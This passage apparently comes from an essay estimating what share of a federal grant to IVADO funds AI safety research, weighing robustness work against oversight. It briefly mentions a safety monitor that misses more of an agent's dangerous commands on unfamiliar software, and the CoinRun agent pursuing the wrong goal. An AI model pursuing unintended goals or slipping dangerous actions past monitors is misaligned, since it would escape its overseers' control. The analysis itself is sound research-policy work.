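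Mitchell and colleagues conclude that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. One of the opening questions of IVADO's 2025 semester, by contrast, was how to create agents that don't need constant supervision. It is reasonable to also ask how to make them safe if companies will build them regardless, but that doesn't address the objection that more people will stop supervising agents as the agents improve.

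Defenders of robustness research can reply that nothing is safe unless it is reliable. An agent with good goals is still dangerous if it misreads an unfamiliar situation. Many safety measures are also AI systems, and they have to work in conditions their designers did not foresee. If a monitor blocks 99 per cent of an agent's dangerous commands in tests but only 70 per cent on a new kind of software, it lets through 30 times as large a share of them on the new software. Bengio's proposed guardrail would have the same weakness if it estimated risks badly in new situations.

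This reply is correct, but it doesn't justify the broad estimate. A safety monitor also needs electricity, but power generation doesn't count as safety research. The CoinRun agent shows that a system can be robust and still pursue the wrong goal, and more robustness then makes the problem worse. The estimate should depend on whether the research helps people notice and limit dangerous behaviour or mainly helps them use AI for more things.

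By that standard, some work outside R10 should count. Bei Jiang's R4 project on statistics for rare failures could help a regulator see how little a thousand successful tests prove. R1's system for decoding movement from brain signals should not count, though it may help people with paralysis. Inside R10, whether the project on robust autonomous agents counts depends on what it produces. A method that only makes cars drive better would mostly help companies sell them, so it has a weaker claim than a driving simulator that reveals how cars fail, which would help regulators decide whether to allow them on the road.

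Adding projects like Jiang's would raise the middle estimate and removing the second kind would lower it, probably by less than the uncertainty about how IVADO divides the money. The best estimate is therefore that 2 to 3 per cent of the federal grant supports safety research in general. Probably less than 1 per cent supports research on keeping control of very powerful AI.
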